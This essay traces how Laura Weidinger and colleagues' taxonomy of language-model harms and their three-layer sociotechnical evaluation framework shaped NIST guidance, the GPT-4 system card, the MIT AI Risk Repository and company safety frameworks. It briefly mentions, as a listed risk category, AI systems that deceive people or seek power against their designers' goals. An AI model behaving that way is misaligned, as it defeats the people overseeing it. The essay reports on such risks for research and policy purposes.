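# The influence of Laura Weidinger's harm taxonomies on AI policy and industry practice

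## The taxonomy of language-model harms and how its influence can be measured

Laura Weidinger studies how to evaluate the safety of AI systems. The biography for her 2024 talk *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of AI systems* lists her as a Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory. In May 2026 her home page described her as a "Responsible AI Researcher & Speaker" and named no employer, so it is unclear whether she still works there.

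Weidinger is known for a taxonomy of language-model harms, a list that sorts possible harms into named categories. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and developers use them to build chatbots. Both versions of the taxonomy predate ChatGPT. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) set it out in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which runs to 41 pages without the bibliography. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) cut it to sixteen pages, including references, in *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, written for the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. *Selected Research*, a page on Weidinger's website, lists the 2022 paper as the "peer-reviewed, abbreviated version" of the 2021 report. A 2023 follow-up paper covers testing for harms at three layers, which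 McKay, in *Google DeepMind Proposes Framework for Social and Ethical AI Risk Assessment*, names as capability, human interaction and systemic impact.

"Weidinger's taxonomy" is a team's work, and the same twenty-three people wrote both the 2021 and 2022 versions. John Mellor is listed second in 2021 and Jonathan Uesato in 2022, while Iason Gabriel is last both times. The other authors include Maribeth Rauh, Conor Griffin, Lisa Anne Hendricks, William Isaac and Geoffrey Irving. Three of the team listed a university affiliation alongside DeepMind: Myra Cheng (California Institute of Technology), Atoosa Kasirzadeh (Toronto) and Abeba Birhane (University College Dublin).

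### Six risk areas

The team began in autumn 2020 and finished the report in summer 2021. It held horizon-scanning workshops at DeepMind, in which researchers from several disciplines tried to foresee problems. It then searched benchmark papers, work in gender studies and political science, and the news for problems the workshops had missed. It identified 21 risks in six areas.

The table uses the 2022 area names, but its counts come from the 2021 report. That report labels each risk "observed" if it had already appeared, or "anticipated" if the authors thought more work was needed to establish when it would matter.

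| Risk area | How the harm arises | An example from the two papers | Observed / anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | The model mirrors unjust or toxic language in its training data | GPT-3, an OpenAI model, linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases | 4 / 0 |
| Information hazards | The model leaks private or sensitive information, or infers it correctly | GPT-2, its predecessor, gave out phone numbers and email addresses | 1 / 2 |
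| Misinformation harms | The model gives false or poor information, with no ill intent on the user's side | A chatbot tells a traveller that Britain drives on the right | 3 / 0 |
| Malicious uses | Someone uses the model to cause harm | A student's fake blog post, written with GPT-3, topped the site Hacker News | 0 / 4 |
| Human-computer interaction harms | The user trusts a chatbot too much or treats it as human | A submissive assistant with a woman's name reinforces a stereotype | 1 / 2 |
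| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Wide use of the models benefits some groups at a cost to others | Data centres draw large amounts of energy and fresh water | 2 / 2 |

The taxonomy classifies eleven risks as observed and ten as anticipated. It does not grade them in any other way, including by severity, so anyone deciding which to tackle first has to use other criteria.

An entry in the 2021 report usually opens with a made-up exchange between a user and a model, except for environmental and economic risks, which do not fit that format. It then gives the label, an account of how the harm arises, examples and complications. The 2022 paper covers observed risks in a more regular order, giving the causal mechanism, then the evidence, then ways to reduce the harm. For privacy leaks, the mechanism is that a model can memorise pieces of its training text and repeat them. As evidence, the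 paper reports that GPT-2 gave out phone numbers and email addresses from its training data without anyone trying to trick it, and that Copilot, a coding assistant based on GPT-3, leaked working API keys, the codes that let one program use another's services. The paper suggests differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a dataset, but notes that developers had fine-tuned only small models in this way and that nobody yet knew whether the method suited training large ones from scratch.

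### From the 2021 report to the 2022 paper

Shortening the text changed the taxonomy a little. The abstract of the 2022 paper still refers to twenty-one risks, but the body has headings for only twenty, ten observed and ten anticipated. The team merged the risk of leaking private information with that of leaking other secrets, and did the same for the risks of inferring them. It folded advice to do something unethical or illegal into the entry on material harm from misinformation. It also split one entry on exploiting users' trust into two, one about private information and one about manipulation.

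Two risks changed labels. Unequal access to the benefits of language models went from observed to anticipated, and disinformation went from anticipated to observed. The evidence for disinformation had hardly changed, since the 2021 report already included the student's fake blog post but labelled the risk anticipated. The line between the two labels was evidently a matter of judgement, and a reader should not rely on it too heavily.

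The later version omits the sample dialogues and a discussion that traced each risk to its origin in the making of a model. It also renames "Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity" as "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion", and "Automation, Access, and Environmental Harms" as "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms". When a later document cites the work, the category names it uses can therefore show which version its writers used.

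"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" (2021) describes itself as "a snapshot in time" and its taxonomy as "merely a starting point". It does not weigh benefits against risks. It leaves out most harms that occur before a model goes into use, such as the working conditions of people who label training data, hardware supply chains and the environmental impact of training. It also excludes risks peculiar to a specific application, risks from models that combine language with images or robotics, and anything that depends on superintelligence or on capabilities several years off. Applying the taxonomy to a system that reads images and operates machinery therefore goes beyond its stated scope, though Weidinger and her colleagues thought some of their points would carry over.

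### A wrong dose

Suppose someone asks a general-purpose chatbot how much of a painkiller to take. The chatbot names a dose that is too high, and the person takes it.

Weidinger and colleagues mention wrong medical dosages outright, under misinformation harms. Their explanation goes back to how a language model works. The model assigns a probability to a text *w* by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces, each given the pieces before it:

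p(w) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

Training adjusts the model so that this number rises for the texts in the training data. No term in the formula measures whether a text is true. A sentence with the wrong dose may differ from the correct one by a single digit, just as "birds can fly" differs from "birds cannot fly" by a few letters, and early language models did not reliably distinguish such pairs. Removing every error from the training data would not fix the problem either. In the 2021 report's example, a model trained only on the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may still assign a high probability to "Leila owns a cat".

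A wrong dose from a chatbot causes harm when someone acts on it, and the reasons people act on such advice belong to human-computer interaction harms. A chatbot that talks like a person can lead users to credit it with a person's competence. Weidinger and colleagues cite experiments in which people responded socially to human-like chatbots while knowing that they were machines. In 2021 they connected misinformation to these interaction harms, arguing that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time. People learn to rely on the more accurate model and stop checking, so they are more likely to act on the errors it still makes.

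The case therefore fits both areas, but the remedies depend on which one is chosen. Misinformation is an observed risk, and its remedies change how the model answers, by having it look up and cite sources or decline medical questions. If the case is classed as overreliance, it is an anticipated risk, and the remedies change the product, for instance by filtering out sentences in which the chatbot refers to itself as though it were a person. If the chatbot had given the right dose in English and the wrong one in Czech, the case could also count as discrimination, which in the taxonomy includes poor performance in some languages.

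This overlap arises because the team defined misinformation by the output, malicious use by the user's intention, and interaction harms by the conversation, and one incident can have several of these features. The team clearly classified false text requested in order to deceive as malicious use, but it did not separate a false answer from misplaced trust in that answer. The overlap hardly matters for a checklist, since a harm that appears twice is at least not missing, but it would matter to a legislator who wanted to attach a separate duty to each category.

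A company that tests its chatbot on drug doses could file the test under either of two areas of the taxonomy, or under its own heading, such as "health". Nobody can tell from the test alone whether the company's staff have read Weidinger.

### Four degrees of influence

Separating four degrees of influence is useful because discussions of a paper's "impact" tend to treat a footnote and a legal duty alike. The drug dose example can illustrate all four.

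The weakest evidence of influence is the supporting citation, where a document cites Weidinger's work as the source for a single statement. For example, a ministry might write that chatbots can give dangerous medical advice and cite Weidinger in a footnote. The ministry would probably have made the same statement without her work, citing another source.

A work is an input to a choice when an organisation reports using it to help decide what to test, cover or prioritise. For example, a developer might explain that it added questions about drug doses to its tests after consulting the taxonomy. This is much stronger evidence of influence than a citation that isn't tied to a decision. But it is the developer's own account of its reasons, and developers have an incentive to appear thorough.

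In structural reuse, a document adopts the taxonomy's categories, with or without changes. For example, a standards body might publish a risk list with the same six areas, two of them renamed, and cite its source. Readers can check for structural reuse themselves by comparing the texts.

The taxonomy is used in practice when a developer tests for its categories and reports results for each, or when a regulator requires it to do so. Evidence of such use has to come from test reports or legal texts, because an organisation can publish a framework with six categories and never test for any of them.

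A work does not have to move through the four degrees in order. A textbook may reproduce the whole taxonomy without affecting any system, while a company may change its test plan because of one entry and ignore the other five areas. Weidinger and colleagues wanted to support decisions in organisations that work on language models, inform public discussion and guide work on reducing the harms. These aims suggest what standard to apply. Supporting citations contribute something to public discussion, but evidence that the taxonomy met the other two aims has to come from the stronger degrees.

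Citation counts measure attention and cannot substitute for any of this. They combine borrowed categories, passing mentions and criticism, mostly from other researchers rather than governments or companies. Adoption at Google DeepMind also needs careful interpretation because, according to *Selected Research*, Weidinger contributed to several of the company's models, including Gopher, Sparrow and Gemini. If the company uses a taxonomy that its own staff wrote, that counts as adoption and may well affect what it tests, but it is poor evidence that the idea spread beyond the company.

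Resemblance to the taxonomy, without a citation, does not prove any of the four degrees of influence. The taxonomy collected concerns that others had already raised, and Weidinger and her colleagues say that several of its risks are neither new nor exclusive to language models. They cite the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper by Emily Bender and colleagues on exclusionary norms, the danger of freezing a society's values into a model, and the environmental impact of training. They cite a workshop report by Alex Tamkin and colleagues, also from 2021, on the difficulty of foreseeing every misuse. In 2022 they claimed novelty for the comprehensive taxonomy, not for the individual concerns. Two documents that both list bias, privacy and misinformation may therefore share earlier sources, without either having influenced the other.

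Policymakers could also have borrowed from many other lists. *26 Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a catalogue from the American research institute Ai2, includes a typology of harmful online content that covers hate, misinformation and scams. All three also appear in Weidinger's taxonomy, although the typology deals with online content in general rather than language models. An official drawing up a list of AI risks could have started from that typology, Bender's paper or newspaper coverage and arrived at much the same headings.

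Even an unusual label can be misleading evidence of the taxonomy's influence. Few civil servants would coin "information hazards" by themselves, but they could have taken it from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Weidinger's team did. Bostrom had published a typology of such hazards in 2011.

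## Where the taxonomy appears in government, standards and company documents

In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, a companion to the general framework it had released in January 2023. The profile defines twelve risks of generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images or other content, and suggests ways to manage them. Its reference list includes all three of Weidinger's papers: the 2021 report, the 2022 taxonomy and the 2023 paper on testing at three layers. However, the placement of the citations makes this a weaker endorsement than the list alone would suggest.

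### Citations in official reports

The agency links to the 2021 report in the section on confabulation, its word for false content that a system presents with confidence. It links to the 2022 paper in the section on data privacy and apparently again under intellectual property, where the concern is that a model reproduces copyrighted text it has memorised. It links to the 2023 paper in the section on information integrity, which deals with misinformation and disinformation. These are all supporting citations among many others. The confabulation section, for instance, also links to a survey of research on hallucination and a study of language models' errors about the law.

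NIST may have drawn on the taxonomy when it wrote, under data privacy, that models "may leak, generate, or correctly infer sensitive information about individuals". Weidinger's team had described information hazards as arising from leaks and correct inference, and the section links to their 2022 paper. But it also links to research on extracting training data from models and on inferring personal details from text, which together could have supplied the wording.

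NIST says it drew on an online public working group, public comments and several formal requests for information when it wrote the profile. The working group concentrated on governance, tracing the origin of content, testing before release and disclosing incidents, and the suggested actions mainly address those four subjects. NIST does not credit Weidinger anywhere in the profile for the list of twelve risks. It does credit a source for a grouping it suggests in a footnote, where it says organisations could sort the risks into technical failures, misuse by humans and risks to society. It attributes this grouping in part to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a review of the evidence that the British government published.

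The wrong painkiller dose fits oddly into that grouping. The chatbot's false answer counts as a technical failure, but the user's misplaced trust falls under what the profile calls "human-AI configuration", which the footnote lists as misuse by humans. Weidinger's team would not have classed that trust as misuse, because they reserved malicious use for people who mean harm and gave misplaced trust its own area.

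The two lists overlap a good deal. Each of the taxonomy's six risk areas matches at least one of the profile's twelve risks, such as harmful bias or environmental impacts. The profile has no entry for jobs and inequality, which Weidinger's last area covers, although it mentions labour markets as an example of effects that reach beyond a single system. The taxonomy has no separate entry for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, abusive sexual imagery, or faulty components that a developer takes from suppliers, all of which the profile lists. This is partly because Weidinger's team wrote about text and left out models that combine it with images. Two groups reading the same literature could be expected to produce lists that overlap about this much.

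The profile also has limited authority. NIST wrote it under an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The framework it belongs to was voluntary from the start, so companies would not have had to follow the taxonomy even if NIST had copied it word for word.

The International AI Safety Report is backed by more governments but covers taxonomies more briefly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition with guidance from more than a hundred experts, including nominees of over thirty countries and international organisations. Their chapter on risk management lists "risk taxonomy" in a table of methods for identifying risks, alongside forecasting and scenario planning. The text below the table adds that taxonomies can be a starting point for working out which risks matter in a given field of use, and cites four works, apparently including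 Weidinger's 2022 paper. Her team had described their own taxonomy in the same way, but the description applies equally to the other three works.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the taxonomy, belongs to the report's writing group, but the report sorts risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. This is close to the grouping in the NIST footnote, which drew on an earlier report in the same series. Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, which excluded bias, privacy, environmental impacts and copyright, all covered in the 2025 edition. The first three are central to Weidinger's taxonomy, so the report recommends taxonomies as a tool but leaves much of this one's subject matter to other bodies, such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

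### How OpenAI chose its testers

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, provides a stronger link. A system card is a developer's public report on the risks of an AI system it has released and the tests it ran. In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than fifty, to probe GPT-4 for harmful or faulty behaviour, a practice known as red teaming. According to the card, the factors that determined which fields the experts came from included growing user interest in language models in those fields and "prior observed risks in language models and AI systems". OpenAI cites two works for the observed risks, including Weidinger's 2021 report.

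By OpenAI's own account, the report informed the company's choice of experts. How much it contributed is harder to say, because OpenAI does not specify which source led it to include which field. The experts came mainly from fairness, alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), online trust and safety, misinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and health care. Fairness, misinformation, economics and human-computer interaction fit Weidinger's areas well. Chemistry, biology and nuclear risk probably came from another source. OpenAI would very likely have invited fairness researchers anyway, since the card's discussion of bias cites seven other works alongside Weidinger's.

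OpenAI concedes that its way of finding researchers probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. A taxonomy written mostly by staff of a rival laboratory is one way they come to have a risk in mind. If the taxonomy influenced the selection, it may have done so less through the citation than by helping to establish, over the preceding year, which problems people in the field considered standard. No document could prove that kind of influence, so it would be wrong to count it here.

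The card's other citations of the 2021 report only support general remarks about the effects of language models on society and give background on harmful content. OpenAI cites the 2022 paper in a footnote to a list of twelve risks it explored, including hallucinations, privacy, weapons proliferation, economic impacts and overreliance. In the footnote, OpenAI says the list is not meant to be an "optimal, hierarchical taxonomy", acknowledges that it may still favour some perspectives, and warns that its categories overlap. It then refers readers to Weidinger's paper and one other for more on using taxonomies of harm.

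In one passage, OpenAI observes that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users who get correct answers on familiar subjects learn to trust the model on others. Weidinger's team made much the same argument in 2021 about a model that is right 99% of the time. OpenAI's writers knew the 2021 report and may have taken the idea from it, but the passage doesn't cite it, and anyone who watches people use a mostly reliable machine could reach the same conclusion.

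The GPT-4 system card also doesn't show OpenAI using the taxonomy in practice. During training, OpenAI ran automated tests to compare how often successive versions of GPT-4 produced unwanted content. The categories for those tests came from OpenAI's own content policy and included hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice. The experts' findings led to further testing and changes to the model, but that work was based on the experts' fields and what they found, with no sign that Weidinger's six areas guided it.

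### Six areas become seven domains

The best evidence of structural reuse comes from university researchers. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) tried to collect every general classification of AI risks they could find and put the contents in one public database. The project is based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with co-authors in Australia and Belgium. A systematic search found 17,288 records, of which 43 met the criteria, and expert recommendations had added another 31 by the end of 2025. The team extracted 1,725 risks from these 74 documents.

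The team built two classifications to sort the risks. The Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes a risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after release. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of harm. The team developed both through best-fit framework synthesis, a method in which researchers try to sort data with an existing framework and change it wherever the data do not fit.

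Slattery and colleagues almost certainly based their Domain Taxonomy on Weidinger's 2022 paper. Similar headings alone would not show this, but they state that they revised one existing taxonomy, so the only question is which one. Their first six domains follow Weidinger's six areas in the same order. They quote "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" from the taxonomy they revised as an example of a risk, which fits the merged entry on leaks in the 2022 version. The heading "Socioeconomic & environmental harm" also matches the 2022 version rather than the 2021 one. "Toxicity" in the first domain appears in the 2021 heading, but the word is so common in the field that this is weak evidence for the 2021 version.

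| Weidinger's risk area (2022) | Domain in the MIT repository | Subdomains without an entry of their own in Weidinger's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Discrimination & toxicity | None |
| Information hazards | Privacy & security | Security vulnerabilities of AI systems and attacks on them |
| Misinformation harms | Misinformation | Pollution of the information ecosystem |
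| Malicious uses | Malicious actors & misuse | None, though the domain now names chemical, biological and nuclear weapons |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Human-computer interaction | Loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic & environmental harm | Competitive dynamics between developers or states; governance failure |
| No counterpart | AI system safety, failures & limitations | All six, including AI systems that pursue their own goals, dangerous capabilities and lack of transparency |

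The main change is the seventh domain, which includes risks from AI systems that deceive people or seek power in pursuit of goals their designers did not intend, and risks from many AI systems interacting. Weidinger's team had excluded far-off capabilities from the taxonomy, so a database that aimed to cover the whole field needed a place for them. More than three-quarters of the 74 documents cover some part of this domain, although only 7% cover multi-agent risks and 3% cover the welfare of AI systems. Anyone who had treated the original six areas as a complete list of AI risks would have missed a subject that most other lists include.

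The other additions are similar. Competition between developers, for example, can lead them to release unsafe systems, and weak regulation can let them do it. These conditions make many harms more likely, whereas Weidinger's team mostly listed harms that follow from using a language model. Slattery and colleagues explain in their method that they kept making such changes until the framework could accommodate all the relevant risks. They were eventually able to assign 1,506 of the 1,725 entries to a domain. Most of the rest lacked the necessary detail or did not describe a risk.

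The repository also keeps the taxonomy's overlaps and adds one. Wrong advice about a painkiller dose could fall under false or misleading information, or under overreliance and unsafe use, whose description mentions medical emergencies. The seventh domain adds a third option, lack of capability or robustness. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that one risk may span several domains. They have not yet tested whether independent users would sort new risks the same way.

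In one respect, the repository is clearly better evidence of Weidinger's influence than adoption at Google DeepMind, because its creators work elsewhere and had 74 frameworks to choose from. The average framework covers only eight of the repository's twenty-four subdomains. They chose Weidinger's as the base and kept all six of its areas in recognisable form, which suggests that they found it unusually useful. The repository also lets people use her categories without reading her paper. A company that adopts the seven domains as a checklist has in effect adopted her six areas, though its documents may cite only MIT.

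It is less clear who has used the repository in practice. Slattery and colleagues recommend the twenty-four subdomains to developers for design reviews, suggest that auditors build their procedures around the seven domains, and argue that the database could help regulators clarify vague legal terms such as "high-risk AI systems". These are proposals, and evidence that a regulator had adopted them would have to come from its own documents.

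### How companies choose the risks they act on

The documents in which AI companies commit to act on risks start from dangerous capabilities rather than a taxonomy of harms. In a policy called a frontier safety framework, a developer picks a capability that could lead to severe harm, sets a threshold for it, and says what it will do if a model crosses that threshold. In one example from Bengio and colleagues, a developer commits to stronger security, restrictions on deployment and real-time monitoring if it finds that its model could meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

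Their summary of twelve companies' frameworks as of February 2026 shows how short the resulting lists are. OpenAI's covered biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's covered CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research, with cyber operations under assessment. Google DeepMind's covered misuse for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, along with machine-learning research and misalignment (a system working against what people want from it). Only malicious use and, to some extent, manipulation correspond to anything in Weidinger's six areas, even at Google DeepMind, where her team wrote the taxonomy.

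Two of the twelve companies cover more of the taxonomy's harms than the others. The chipmaker NVIDIA includes unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere, a developer of language models for businesses, includes discriminatory outcomes that arise in ordinary use. The summary does not list privacy or environmental harm among the risks for any of the twelve. The other companies may handle such harms through usage policies or ordinary product testing, but the threshold that can stop a release is usually tied to other risks.

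Bengio and colleagues also treat threat modelling and risk taxonomies as prominent methods for identifying risks. In threat modelling, an organisation works through how a particular harm could come about step by step. They name Meta and Anthropic as users of threat modelling, but for taxonomies they cite only the lists themselves and name no company that works from one. The evidence is thin because they offer only examples, but it fits the pattern of the frameworks, where the developer begins with a few routes to catastrophe and examines them in detail.

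The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is closer to law than any of these documents because it supports compliance with the EU's AI Act. As Bengio and colleagues describe the code, developers should document their models, respect copyright and, for the most advanced models, run evaluations, assess and reduce risks, secure their information and report serious incidents. A company could use Weidinger's areas to organise its evaluations under the code, but these practices do not depend on them.

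Bengio and colleagues point out that the companies' narrowly focused frameworks put less emphasis on some prominent risks, such as intimate images made without consent and unlawful surveillance. Weidinger's taxonomy has included surveillance under malicious uses since 2021.

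## Sociotechnical evaluation: what it means and how far it spread

Frontier safety frameworks rely on tests of what a model can do. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argue that such tests cannot establish whether a system is safe, because whether a capability causes harm depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and in what setting. They propose sociotechnical evaluation, which means testing an AI system together with the people who use it and the society it affects. All thirteen authors worked at Google DeepMind, and several had also co-written the taxonomy.

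### An idea from safety engineering

The argument comes from system safety engineering, and Weidinger's team relies mainly on Nancy Leveson's work in that field. Older safety methods came from industries that handled hazardous materials under controlled conditions. Engineers examined each component or step, worked out how it could fail, and treated the combined results as an assessment of the whole plant. This method doesn't work when software and people interact freely, because their interaction can cause an accident even when no single part has failed. The team considers tests of a model's outputs, training data or filters to be component tests, which it calls critical but insufficient.

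The word "sociotechnical" was in use before Weidinger's team adopted it. Sociotechnical approaches have a long history in safety engineering, as noted in *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, a reading list from the American research institute Data & Society. In AI, Andrew Selbst and colleagues had argued by 2019 that sociotechnical systems need both people and machines to work as intended. Renee Shelby and colleagues used the word in 2023 for a taxonomy of harms from algorithmic systems, whereas Weidinger's team applied it to a way of testing. In July 2023, three months before Weidinger's paper, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson wrote in *Science* that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Data & Society's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026), an explainer first issued in 2024, quotes them and makes its case without relying on Weidinger.

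The 2023 paper's own contribution is to sort tests into three layers by how much context they include, suggest methods for each layer, and count the tests that already existed.

### The wrong dose at three layers

The chatbot that recommends too much of a painkiller shows how the layers differ. The tests below are illustrations, not taken from the paper, which uses misinformation as its worked example.

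At the capability layer, testers study the model and its technical parts. They could ask the chatbot several hundred dosing questions, have pharmacists mark the answers, and repeat the questions in Czech to see whether the error rate rises. A developer can rerun this test cheaply while training the model. The test would measure how often the chatbot is wrong, but not how many people would take the wrong dose.

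Tests at the human interaction layer need human participants. Researchers could plant errors in some of a chatbot's answers, then ask volunteers to use it to choose a drug dose for an invented patient, so that nobody actually takes the drug. They would count how many volunteers copied the error and how many checked the packet. They could also bring the same people back after two months of using the chatbot, because Weidinger and colleagues expect some effects to appear only with prolonged use.

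For the systemic impact layer, a health ministry could ask the company to release the chatbot in some regions before others, then compare overdose admissions and calls to poison centres. It could also check whether people had stopped asking pharmacists. An effect too small to notice in a few hundred conversations may show up across a population. But admissions also vary with flu seasons and drug prices, so the comparison could easily be inconclusive even if the chatbot was doing harm. The 2023 paper concedes that systemic effects are hard to assess for this sort of reason.

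A little arithmetic shows why the middle layer matters. Let *e* be the share of answers that give a wrong dose and *f* the share of users who follow a wrong answer. The share of conversations that end with someone following a wrong dose is then

e × f

In a hypothetical example, chatbot A gives the wrong medicine dose in 2% of conversations and sounds so competent that 80% of users follow its errors. Chatbot B is wrong in 5% of conversations, but it tells users to check the packet, and only 20% follow its errors. A would rank as safer on a capability test, yet users would take a wrong dose in 1.6% of conversations with A and 1.0% with B. No test of the model alone could measure the share of users who follow its errors.

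Weidinger's team also apply the layers to the catastrophic risks in frontier safety frameworks, even though one successful user is enough to cause harm there. For dangerous biological information, they suggest testing whether the model can produce it, how likely people are to follow hazardous instructions by accident, how much friction a malicious user meets, and how a resulting biological agent might spread. A developer that sets its threshold at "meaningfully helping novices" is making a claim about people, so it would need novices, or a good substitute for them, to test it.

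Testers can work on all the layers at once rather than in stages, and the boundaries between layers are gradual. Red teaming, for example, normally belongs to the capability layer, but it becomes a human interaction test if the question is how hard the testers found it to make the model misbehave.

### Who should do the testing

In *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, a summary for DeepMind's website, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) assign the main responsibility at each layer to whoever is best placed to do the work. Model developers test capabilities. Companies that build applications, along with designated public authorities, test how the product works for different users. Governments and other outside bodies assess the effects on society, the economy and the environment. Often one company builds both the model and the chatbot, so it would have to run both the dosing questions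 and the experiment with volunteers.

The full paper adds a role for independent testers at the capability layer. Developers tend to improve a model on the tests they run often, and a score stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Weidinger and colleagues therefore want outsiders to hold some tests that developers cannot see. They also want results to have consequences, which could include delaying a release or suspending a system already in use.

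This division of labour has a weak point at the outermost layer. A health ministry can count overdoses, but only the company running a chatbot knows how many people asked it about painkillers. The paper notes that application developers hold usage data that would help with systemic evaluation, but the framework does not oblige them to share it.

### Counting the tests that exist

To find out how much of this testing was already happening, the team collected every relevant test that its members and reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. A test qualified if someone had applied it to a generative AI system and it either consisted of a set of inputs and a metric or used a method such as red teaming or a user study. The team coded each test by the kind of output it examined, its risk area and its layer.

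Weidinger and Isaac report that 85.6% of the tests were at the capability layer, 9.1% at the human interaction layer and 5.3% at the systemic impact layer. Three-quarters of all tests examined text. Only four dealt with audio and none with video.

The percentages are based on kinds of test, not on how often people run them or how much effort they take. Anyone can copy a benchmark, while a study with volunteers may take months, so even a field that took users seriously would probably publish more benchmarks than studies. The gaps within a layer are harder to excuse. The team found 83 tests of representation harms, such as stereotyping, and 17% of them covered the association between binary gender and occupation. Many other traits, such as disability, age and religion, received much less attention.

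The team revised the taxonomy for this count. It still had six areas, but "human-computer interaction harms" became "human autonomy and integrity harms", which included overreliance. The socioeconomic area now covered exploitative labour in preparing data, which the 2021 report had left out. The team presented the new list as a synthesis of earlier ones, including Weidinger's, and did not claim it was new.

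Rauh, Marchal and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, in October 2024. They replaced the informal collection with a systematic search of academic databases, the websites of AI policy organisations and the system cards of major models. They covered English-language work from January 2018 to 15 December 2023 and labelled more than 200 tests. Maribeth Rauh led this version, and Weidinger is its last author.

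The better method gave similar results. Most tests still examined the model alone, though tests with more context were more common for socioeconomic and environmental harms and for human autonomy. Of the 95 representation and toxicity tests, 23% measured bias through gender and occupation. Rauh and colleagues attribute part of that habit to the reuse of benchmarks. Winogender and WinoBias tested whether a program could work out which person a pronoun referred to. Developers later used them as general tests of social bias, and researchers then applied the same narrow idea to images. Rauh and colleagues also suggest that tests focus on outputs partly because outsiders can question a commercial model through its public interface but usually cannot inspect its training data or filters.

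*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2024 survey as finding that less than 6% of tests accounted for human interaction and less than 10% for broader context. In the 2023 figures, human interaction had the larger share, at 9.1% against 5.3% for broader context. The added tests may have reversed the order, or someone may have swapped the labels, since the 2023 figures would fit the later statement if exchanged. Both versions place at least four-fifths of the tests at the capability layer, so the main finding stands, but it is unclear which of the two outer layers has fewer tests.

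### Weidinger's later position

The 2025 paper is more an argument about what testing would need to become a science than a defence of the three layers. Weidinger shares first authorship with Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, and the other authors include researchers from Microsoft, Hugging Face, Stanford and Anthropic. This group is broader than the 2023 DeepMind team, although authorship does not commit the researchers' employers to anything.

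Weidinger and colleagues look at how other industries learned to test their products. They advise measuring performance in real use, continually revising the measures, and building institutions that can do both. American drug regulation illustrates the first point. Clinical trials catch many dangers before a drug goes on sale, but rare side effects may emerge only afterwards, so health workers, patients and manufacturers report them to public databases. Such reports helped reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, and led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. An equivalent system for chatbots would collect reports of people who took the wrong dose of a drug on a chatbot's advice.

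The history of car safety shows why measures have to change. Regulators first concentrated on bad drivers, then on whether a car protected the people inside it, and later, in Europe, on whether it protected pedestrians. Each step changed what counted as a safe car. The paper applies this to AI by proposing that problems found in use should shape the tests run before release. For instance, if users keep misunderstanding a model's correct code, developers should start testing whether the code is easy to read as well as whether it runs.

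In 2023 the three layers showed where to test, with only a brief mention of the feedback between them, but by 2025 that feedback had become central. The layers still appear in the example of misinformation. Testers can check accuracy from a model's output, but they need studies of people to learn whether anyone believes the misinformation, and studies of the wider system to learn how it spreads. Raji, Weidinger and their co-authors also admit that generative AI is harder to test than cars or drugs, because it has no fixed purpose, can answer the same question differently each time, and may affect users through relationships that develop over months.

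Their case for institutions is partly about money. Running HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in access fees for commercial models and 20,000 hours on specialised chips, even though Anthropic and Microsoft waived their charges. Long studies of users would need far more funding than benchmarks, and companies have no obvious reason to pay for all of it.

Hanna Wallach of Microsoft, one of the co-authors, led a related paper the same year, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025). She and her colleagues argue that AI researchers should borrow from the social sciences when they design tests, partly so that people outside computing can join the debate over what a concept such as bias means. Their position overlaps with Weidinger's but has separate roots in measurement theory.

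### What public institutions took up

The United States and Britain both had public bodies that could have put sociotechnical evaluation into practice. In the United States the obvious candidate was NIST, whose interest in the approach predated Weidinger's framework. Data & Society's reading list includes NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published nine months before the DeepMind paper, among documents that highlight a sociotechnical approach.

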